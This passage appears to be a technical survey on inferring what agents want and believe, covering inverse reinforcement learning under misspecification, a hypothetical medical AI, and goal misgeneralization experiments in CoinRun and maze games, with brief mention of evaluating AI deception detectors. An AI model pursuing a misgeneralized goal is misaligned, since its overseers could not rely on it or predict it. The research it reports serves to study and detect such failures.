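Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which a model with the wrong goal can predict better than one with the right goal, which is more troubling than the two predicting equally well. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could be right every time, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, its accuracy may drop below 99%.

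Scoring the models by likelihood instead of accuracy does not always fix this. Suppose the enjoyment model gives the person's actions a probability of 0.99 on each of the 99 boring days and 0.01 on the last day. The correct-goal model gives 0.93 on each boring day, because it allows for an occasional rest, and 0.9 on the last day. The enjoyment model's likelihood is 0.99^99 × 0.01, or about 0.0037, and the correct-goal model's is 0.93^99 × 0.9, or about 0.0007. The likelihoods favour the wrong goal by more than 5 to 1, even though the correct-goal model gives 90 times the probability to the person's action on the last day, the only day that tests the difference directly.

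A model with the right goal may not be the best at predicting details, such as which parts of the task the person does first. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect it to be, but they note that language models that ignored grammatical structure historically predicted the next word better than models built around it. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward. To do this, an observer needs some idea of which predictions those are before knowing the goal.

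### How much a small error can matter

If no model of a person is exactly right, it matters whether a nearly correct planner gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. An observer who assumes softmax choice can be wrong about how noisy the person is and still learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If the observer only needs the reward to have the right optimal policies, the person only needs to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee of a correct result if the person deviates from it at all. None of the standard models guarantees a correct result if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the consequences of actions.

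That first analysis counted a reward as either right or wrong. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the size of the error with a version of STARC that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about either the discount factor or where actions lead can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

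Suppose a woman can either do nothing or take a course that loses her 89 points now and gains her 100 next year. Her discount factor is 0.90, so the course is worth −89 + 90 = 1, and under softmax choice she takes it 73.1% of the time. An observer knows the future gain is 100 points but believes her discount factor is 0.92. To explain her choices, the observer must infer that the course loses her 91 points now, since −91 + 92 = 1. A helper who uses this estimate with her real discount factor will value the course at −91 + 90 = −1 and advise against it. If the future gain is large enough, any error in the discount factor can reverse the advice.

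Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, though these errors may matter little in practice. If someone prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 points, softmax choice gives tea a probability of 50.25%, and the opposite preference gives 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This is the largest possible error under STARC because STARC ignores the size of rewards, but the wrong drink would be only 0.01 points worse for the person.

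### Conditions for a proportionate error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a human policy that is arbitrarily close to the model but makes the inferred reward badly wrong, with a squared error greater than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

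An example in the paper's appendix shows how contrived such a policy is, since its bias has to fall exactly on the choice the observer happens to see. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether low or high numbers are more rewarding. Suppose the observer sees a single choice, 0.7, and that people whose parameter is below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the softmax model predicts to land in a tiny interval around 0.7. If the interval is a trillionth wide, this habit affects about one choice in a thousand, so the softmax model is still nearly right overall. But the choice of 0.7 is now overwhelming evidence for a parameter near zero, while under the softmax model it is evidence for a high one.

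Hong and colleagues then rule out such cases by assuming that the policy is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make that action more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

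The KL divergence measures how far the assumed action probabilities are from the person's real ones, and halving it halves the bound on the error. The value of c depends on how strongly log-concave the policies are.

The guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.92, their formula gives a limit of 25, but even a model that predicts nothing, giving all five actions the same probability, has a divergence of at most about 1.6.

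Their experiments suggest that errors in the inferred reward are usually much smaller than in the worst case. In three grid worlds, a simulated agent could stop at a nearby square worth 1 point or continue past lava to a goal whose value the observer had to infer. The agent had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. In some runs it underestimated this risk, and in others it gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the landing pad's position by watching pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward was small when the real and assumed policies differed only slightly.

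Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this human policy into a near-optimal model, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. This is encouraging, but each step of the blend brought the model closer to the human policy, and researchers trying to improve a model of people can't count on their changes doing the same.

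The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, which is small in the course example because the observer puts the cost at 91 when it is 89. STARC gives the same error the maximum distance of 1 because the two rewards lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate criticise the parameter distance for this reason, and also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide. In the experiments, the observer already knew the form of the reward and had to find only one number. An observer who knows that much can probably tolerate an imperfect planner, but the results are weak evidence about an observer who has to infer the whole reward.

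### Assumptions about what counts as rational

People often agree about what others want, so they must have some way of ruling out the anti-rational woman. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Lewis's presumptions about what people can intelligibly want serve a similar purpose. Assuming that people usually choose what is better for them excludes both the anti-rational and the indifferent planner. It is hard to find assumptions that exclude such planners without also excluding the real one.

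Some assumptions are about how an agent reaches a choice. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a different Alice is playing poker with Bob, and she calls with a full house. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards. If Alice were a program, reading the code could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest.

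Other researchers specify the kind of bias in advance. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models users who act optimally on beliefs distorted by missing or false memories. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the biases of a decision-maker with limited attention and tests the method on synthetic behaviour in real driving scenarios. Such models can explain a mistake that softmax choice treats as noise, but only if it is of the assumed kind.

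A third approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is known, then use it where the goal is unknown. This avoids the impossibility result, because a known reward limits which planners fit the observed behavior. It works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

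### Recognising goals despite a habit

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses known goals more directly. In its example, a person leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or an office to the southeast. Going north first is as quick a route to the store as going east first, but this person always goes to the store by heading north through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who assumes only efficient travel cannot tell which destination they are heading for, but one who knows the habit will guess the office.

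GRAIL learns such habits by training a separate imitation policy for each goal, using past trips labelled with their destinations. It then picks the goal whose policy best matches the start of a new trip. Elhadad and colleagues tested a version of the park example on a 9-by-9 grid, with ten simulated trips per goal. After seeing between 20% and 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL had the maximum F1 score of 1.0. A baseline learned its own efficient route to each goal, but both routes began by going east, and it scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about what guessing would achieve.

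In a second test, the agent made unnecessary turns on the spot before each move. The table gives F1 scores for the baseline and two versions of GRAIL, one that copies actions by ordinary supervised learning and one that uses GAIL.

| Possible goals | Share of path seen | Baseline | GRAIL, supervised | GRAIL, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
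| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

GRAIL's advantage was largest with six goals. When there were two goals and the agent took the shortest path without extra turns, the baseline did better than GRAIL, reaching 1.00 after 30% of the path, compared with 0.93 to 0.96.

These agents were simulated, so the results show that GRAIL can learn a consistent habit, not that it can recognise the goals of real people. It also needs a complete list of possible goals and labelled examples of each, and Elhadad and colleagues did not test it after a change in the environment's rules. They describe the route through the park as a bias, which would be part of how the person plans, but the person may take it because they like the park, in which case it belongs in their reward. GRAIL's policy for the store is the same in both cases, so it can be used to recognise where the person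 is going but not to tell whether they would mind if the park closed.

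## A medical AI whose goal is known but whose beliefs are not

The person who reaches the store through the park may wrongly believe that the road to the east is closed, and have no bias or fondness for parks. Bellot and colleagues isolate this problem with an example in which the observer knows an agent's goal and planner but not its beliefs.

### Two models that fit the same patients

The agent is a medical AI that gives each patient treatment A or B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1 in this example, and on unrecorded factors such as fitness. Bellot and colleagues reduce the unrecorded factors to five equally likely hidden cases.

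The AI has learned how often each treatment works. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1 whatever it was before. The AI knows about this effect but has never treated anyone who takes the drug.

The AI's choice depends on its causal model, a set of rules for how each quantity depends on the others. These rules also determine what would happen if someone fixed one of the quantities. The table shows the outcomes under two possible models, where 1 means the patient recovers and 0 means the patient does not.

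| Hidden case | Usual blood pressure | No drug: A | No drug: B | Drug, model 1: A | Drug, model 1: B | Drug, model 2: A | Drug, model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

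Without the drug, the two models predict the same outcome in every case, so no amount of data from ordinary patients could distinguish them. With the drug, an AI that believes model 1 gives B, because under that model B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.2. An AI that believes model 2 gives A, which scores 0.8 under that model, while B scores 0.4.

The models disagree only about cases 2, 3 and 5, where the drug changes the patient's blood pressure. Among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, B cures all and A cures half. This is not a reliable reason to predict B, because those patients are all in cases 1 and 4 and may differ from the others in ways that affect how the treatments work.

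### The condition for ruling out a choice

Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI is "grounded" in its training environment, meaning that it has correct beliefs about what follows each decision there. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the recorded quantities, P for their real probabilities and P̂ for the AI's beliefs. This is reasonable for an AI that learned by trial and error in that environment, but it does not cover what the AI expects when someone sets blood pressure to a fixed value.

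An AI is weakly predictable in a new setting if an observer can prove that it will not make at least one of the available choices, whichever model it has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every choice but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

To rule out A, the observer compares B's worst possible result in the new setting with A's best. The training data show the results for patients whose blood pressure was already 1. A grounded AI could believe that any number of the other patients would recover, from none to all. If B still does better when none of them recover under B and all of them recover under A, no grounded AI will choose A.

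Let Y = 1 mean recovery and let z be the value at which the drug fixes blood pressure, Z. The observer can rule out treatment d* if, for some other treatment d,

P_d(Y=1, Z=z) − [P_d*(Y=1, Z=z) + 1 − P_d*(Z=z)] > 0

The first term is the worst score for d, and the bracket is the best score for d*. The theorem has a longer formula for an AI that sees facts such as a patient's age before choosing. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails for every alternative d, some model that fits all the data makes d* at least as good as the others.

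In the example, 20% of patients have blood pressure 1 and recover under A, and 40% have blood pressure 1 and recover under B. Sixty percent of patients have blood pressure 0. A's score with the drug could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and B's anything from 0.4 to 1. B's worst score minus A's best is −0.4, and A's worst minus B's best is −0.8. Neither difference is above zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

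Better results for B would not have helped. Rearranged, the condition requires B's lead among patients who already have blood pressure 1, measured as a fraction of all patients, to exceed the fraction who do not have it. That fraction is 0.6, and the lead cannot exceed 0.4 even if B cures every patient who already has blood pressure 1 and A cures none of them. In this example, prediction can succeed only if more than half of the training patients already have the blood pressure that the drug produces.

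### Weaker assumptions and successful predictions

Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when the observer knows less. The table gives the smallest lead each treatment could have over the other in the AI's estimation. A number above zero would rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer assumes | B's lead over A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about training; the drug fixes blood pressure at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
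| Beliefs about training that may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A goal that only resembles recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| An unspecified change to blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by random sampling, which tends to miss the extremes. Calculating it directly gives −0.6 and −0.9. The row for new patients covers only those with blood pressure 1. Its bounds are not exact, so the AI might be predictable even where the formula does not show it. The last row holds for any training data. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, its past behaviour does not constrain its choice at all.

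In the third row, the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the recorded outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is recovery. The formula for this row is 0.9 × P_d(Y=1, Z=z) − 1, which is never above zero, so this assumption does not let an observer rule out a treatment, whatever the data. To rule one out, the observer would also need to know how often the AI counts a sick patient as healthy.

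An AI may also fail to notice small differences between treatments. If it reliably picks the better one only when its lead exceeds some amount λ, the guaranteed lead must exceed λ, not just zero.

We can predict the AI's choice when the new setting is familiar enough. Suppose 90% of training patients had blood pressure 1, and 80% of all patients under B both had it and recovered, compared with 30% under A. B's lowest possible score is then 0.8 and A's highest is 0.4, so the AI will choose B.

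It also helps if the AI has learned from several environments. Suppose a hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and salt intake, and only 30% of the AI's usual patients have both at the new values. The observer cannot rule anything out from the usual patients alone. But if the AI has also learned from a trial that fixed blood pressure, and 80% of the patients in that trial already had the new salt intake, the observer has to allow for only the other 20%.

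Knowledge of causes can help even more. If the observer and the AI both know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, then patients whose blood pressure is set to 1 will recover at the same rate as patients whose blood pressure is already 1. B would cure everyone on the drug and A would cure half, so the AI would choose B. Neither model in the table satisfies this assumption. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version, which holds only among patients who share some recorded characteristic, still narrows the range.

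### How a wrong belief produces a wrong goal

Suppose the AI believes model 2 and gives A to patients on the second drug. An observer convinced that it believes model 1 sees it choose a treatment that cures 20% of patients over one that cures 80%. A goal of curing patients while avoiding the combination of B and the second drug would explain every choice the AI has made. A goal of saving money by using a cheaper treatment would not, because the AI gives B to everyone else.

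Suppose the observer was 95% sure that the AI wanted only recovery and gave the other 5% to this more complicated goal. If the observer is certain of model 1, seeing the AI choose A once reduces the 95% to zero. If they had given model 2 a 10% chance, whatever the goal, they would still be about 66% sure that the AI wants only recovery, since 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.05) ≈ 0.66. The goal inferred by the observer who was certain of model 1 could then lead to a bad forecast. If another hospital raises blood pressure to 1 by diet, this observer will expect B, but the AI will choose A again.

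An irrational planner can cause similar confusion, but this AI makes no mistakes given what it believes. The observer has misjudged only its beliefs, as in the example of the person who walked to a closed café.

People seem to consider both beliefs and preferences when they explain a choice. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained an agent's choice of where to eat without knowing whether its beliefs were accurate. Some explanations were about preferences, such as liking one doughnut shop more than another, and others were about beliefs, such as not knowing that a shop was open. Both kinds were rated more highly than explanations based on inconsistency over time.

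### Working out beliefs from many responses

An observer who sees how the AI responds to a range of changes can learn much more about its beliefs. Suppose each patient gets the second drug with probability q, and the AI knows q but not whether a particular patient got the drug. Without the drug, B leads by 0.2. Under model 2 it trails by 0.4 with the drug, so its average lead is

0.2(1 − q) − 0.4q = 0.2 − 0.6q

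This is zero when q is one third. An AI that believes model 2 will therefore switch from B to A as q passes one third, while one that believes model 1 will never switch. If the observer sees the AI switch at one third, they can infer that it must think B trails by 0.4 among patients on the drug.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, apply this step repeatedly. They consider interventions that change a variable regardless of the others, as the drug does, and random mixtures of these interventions. In almost all environments, if an agent chooses optimally under every such mixture, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its score. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

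The proof requires the observer to know how the agent scores outcomes. The agent must know which intervention has been made and do well under a very large set of interventions, and its choice must not affect the environment. The proof therefore does not cover the medical AI, whose treatments affect recovery, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

This theorem does not conflict with the limits that Bellot and colleagues found. Their observer sees only the training environment and tries to predict the agent's responses outside it, whereas Richens and Everitt need those responses as a starting point.

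An observer can infer an agent's beliefs by changing its goal instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the observer gives the agent goals that offer a choice between two outcomes. For example, the agent might have to try an action 100 times and commit in advance to succeeding either at most k times or more than k times. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 on, it acts as if each try succeeds about 70% of the time. If the true probability is 0.7 and the agent reliably achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with 101 steps, the observer can use its choices to estimate the probability to within about 0.07.

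This method requires an agent that pursues the goals it is given and sees the whole state of its environment. It reveals nothing about an agent that can pursue only immediate outcomes. The method recovers how the environment works, since an agent with badly mistaken beliefs would not do well enough for the method to apply. Richens and colleagues show that it would recover the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong, if the observer instead assumed that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the environment.

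Competence is a strong assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that always acts the same way in the same situation will fail any given standard of success on some sufficiently long goal. Where an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model of the world that makes its behaviour look competent. Lu and colleagues therefore use known probabilities to check which parts of the environment the agent handles well, and rely on its choices only there. They make no claim about the other parts, because poor performance could come from bad planning or false beliefs.

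*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average and lets it choose at random. But if the agent sees only part of the situation, as the medical AI does, different hidden processes can produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length. Even a perfect model of what each action leads to does not generally show what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Bellot and colleagues found a similar limit for fairness. Behaviour in training can never show whether the AI believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

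Richens and colleagues present their method as a counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it infers the world model from the policy and the goal. Levine notes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) that recovering both the goal and the model from the policy requires further assumptions.

A doctor could test what the medical AI wants by changing its beliefs. Suppose the doctor shows it a trial of patients who were also taking the second drug, in which B cured 80% and A cured 20%. If the AI trusts the trial and wants only recovery, it will switch to B, but if it is avoiding the combination of B and the second drug, it will keep giving A. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest similarly varying a language model's prompt to see how its beliefs affect its actions. They also warn that a prompt meant to make a model lie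 may change what it believes, so an answer that looks deceptive may be honest.

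## The game agent that seemed to want the coin

Bellot and colleagues knew their medical AI's goal because the AI was hypothetical. Someone who trains a real agent chooses the reward, but still has to find out what goal, if any, the agent has learned from it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used the video game CoinRun to show that the learned goal can differ from the reward.

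### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent controlling it is a neural network whose only input is the pixels on the screen. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

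The agent became good at reaching the coin. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predict the same moves on these levels, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Knowing the reward does not settle which is true, because an agent heading for the end would have earned the same points and training would not have corrected it. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied in inverse reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, the ambiguity affects what the agent learns as well as what an observer can infer.

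*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The lemma doesn't include an estimate of how often this happens.

Langosco and colleagues tested their agent in new levels with the coin at random reachable places. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for.

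They then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. When that share was just 2%, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test levels, and larger shares reduced the misses further. An agent that heads straight for the end can miss its reward only in levels like these, so including even a few of them makes training favour going for the coin.

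### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

An agent might also miss the coin because it plays badly, so Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. If the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, they called it a capability failure. If it reached the end without getting the coin, they called it goal misgeneralization, since reaching the end takes most of the skills the game requires.

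They also proposed a formal test. It compares the probability of a path if the agent is pursuing some goal with its probability if the agent is a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. They tried the test on paths they had constructed themselves in a 20-by-20 grid. Lower numbers in the two middle columns mean the path is more probable.

| Path | −log probability, pursuing a goal | −log probability, device | Probability of pursuing a goal |
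|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the target is now | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The test distinguishes the wandering path from the other two paths but gives those two the same score. Like Xu and Rivera's measure, it can show that some goal explains the behaviour well. Langosco and colleagues use the low reward to show that this goal is the wrong one. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

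*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The paper provisionally counts an agent as capable if a little extra training or prompting would enable it to do the task well. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally, and it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour.

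Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. They then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was getting. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is evidence of lost skill. But an agent that was merely lost would be unlikely to match its partner's mistakes one after another, so following the wrong partner is good evidence of a goal like "follow the partner".

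### Coins collected by accident

The share of coins an agent collects does not reliably show whether it wants them. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This might suggest that the agent wanted the coin but was not very good at getting it.

The researchers also wrote a baseline agent that could not have goals. It switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because a character that keeps going right runs into many coins.

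The gap of 3.63 percentage points is probably not due to chance. If the baseline also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the gap is only about 0.3 points. But a difference in skill could explain the gap. Suppose the baseline survives to reach the coin's part of the level 80% of the time and touches the coin in 70% of those cases, so it gets the coin in 56% of levels. An agent that ignores coins but survives 85% of the time would get the coin in 59.5% of levels, assuming the same 70% rate. Armstrong and colleagues think something like this is the plausible explanation, since their agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

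The small gap does not prove the agent was indifferent to coins either. A careful player may steer around a monster and miss a coin that a clumsy one would have run into, which could hide a real attraction to coins. A better test would run the same agent through the same levels with the coin visible and then invisible, so only the coin could explain a difference.

Langosco and colleagues used a baseline closer to this, based on how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even their agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts. The coin may therefore have influenced them somewhat, though much less than it would influence an agent that was looking for it. The percentages in the two papers are not comparable because the baselines differ.

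Some individual levels reveal more than the averages. In one, Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent. An agent that wanted the coin and knew how to get it would have turned round. However, the training levels gave the agent little reason to go left, so it might not have known how to reach the coin.

Judging by a second agent in the same study, this skill does not seem to have been hard to acquire. The second agent used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. It explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, then produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person can then choose between them by comparing two pictures. Once the coin reward was selected, the agent trained for 100,000 more steps, compared with 200 million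 in the standard agent's original training. It then went back for the coin where the standard agent had stayed stuck.

The ACE agent collected 71.70% of coins. A version that pursued the average of the two rewards, without a human choosing between them, collected 65.42%. Outsiders can't inspect how ACE finds its candidate rewards, so these results are little evidence of whether the method would work elsewhere.

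### Moving right or reaching the wall

Moving the coin gave strong evidence that the agent didn't want it, but left more than one other possible goal. In the training levels the coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or to go right. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back.

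The same network contains a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the agent's learning. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just to the left of the wall. Across 950 images, whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to these estimates. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from them would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

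Even "move right" may overstate the agent's goal. Perhaps it has only habits, such as pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. A researcher could test this by building a dead end where the only way to get further right is to go back to the left first. An agent trying to get as far right as possible should turn back if it can find the route, while one that has only the habits would stay in the dead end. The researcher could also start the character near the right-hand side of a level, with open space to its right and the familiar wall to its left. In both tests the researcher would have to check that the agent can still play competently, since an unfamiliar layout might confuse it.

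Shah and colleagues accept "move right" as a description of the agent's goal as long as the behaviour achieves it, and they accept any other goal that the behaviour achieves equally well. A realist would say that the permeable wall has ruled out one hypothesis about what drives the agent but leaves several others possible.

### A mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a related agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

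For this agent, going to the corner in training was not quite equivalent to going to the cheese, because a mouse that stopped in the corner would often have missed the cheese. But heading for the top right and then going to the cheese once it was near would have worked every time.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They predicted each outcome from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the distance from the fork to the cheese along the maze's path. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The greater any of these distances was, the less likely the agent was to reach the cheese.

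They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. A single goal with two parts that stays the same in every context could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the mouse values both the cheese and the corner at 10 points, and each step away reduces the value by 10%. A corner 10 steps away is worth 3.5 points. The mouse goes to the cheese if it is 5 steps away, where it is worth 5.9 points, but goes to the corner if the cheese is 15 steps away, where it is worth only 2.1.

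The straight-line distance is harder to explain this way, because a mouse has to walk around the walls. If cheese just behind a wall attracts the mouse more than cheese that is equally far on foot but further in a straight line, the agent is not simply weighing rewards against steps. However, leaving this distance out of the prediction lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and Mini and colleagues are cautious about whether it affects the mouse's choices.

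### Changing what the network computes

Mini and colleagues then altered the network itself. As the network processes an image of the maze, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. About halfway through, these form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 numbers each. In 11 of the channels, high values appeared at the position corresponding to the cheese and moved when the researchers moved the cheese.

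To test whether these channels affect the route, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels seem to affect behaviour mainly by tracking the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

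A simpler change, setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the part of the maze that the activation represented. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. On mazes 13 squares wide, the average probability of each step on the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving real cheese to the square worked better than either, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

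The researchers also recorded activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved through the maze made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing activations in a maze with those in a version where the mouse could get further into the corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

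These experiments may have changed what the agent perceives without changing its goal. The high activation may make the rest of the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though not in every maze. This would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network was already detecting the cheese.

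The results are good evidence that the cheese's position helps determine the agent's route, which could not be explained if the agent's only goal were to reach the corner. They are also evidence against reaching the cheese being its only goal, because even the edited agent sometimes ignored the new target. But the results fit both several context-dependent goals and one compound goal, since either would use the cheese's position. To distinguish between these, researchers would need to find a part of the network that changes how much the cheese matters without changing where it appears to be.

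*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game with three keys and a gem. In training, the agent had to collect the keys in a fixed order to unlock the way to the gem. In a maze with no locks, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. The same channels in this network responded to every target, at different strengths, so there was no equivalent of a cheese channel to edit. According to the summary, such an edit can reliably redirect an agent through a mechanism it does not normally use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for goals and plans inside a language model.

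### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

More recent work tries to prevent goal misgeneralization during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that ordinary training maximises the average score, which a few informative levels barely affect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this mouse.

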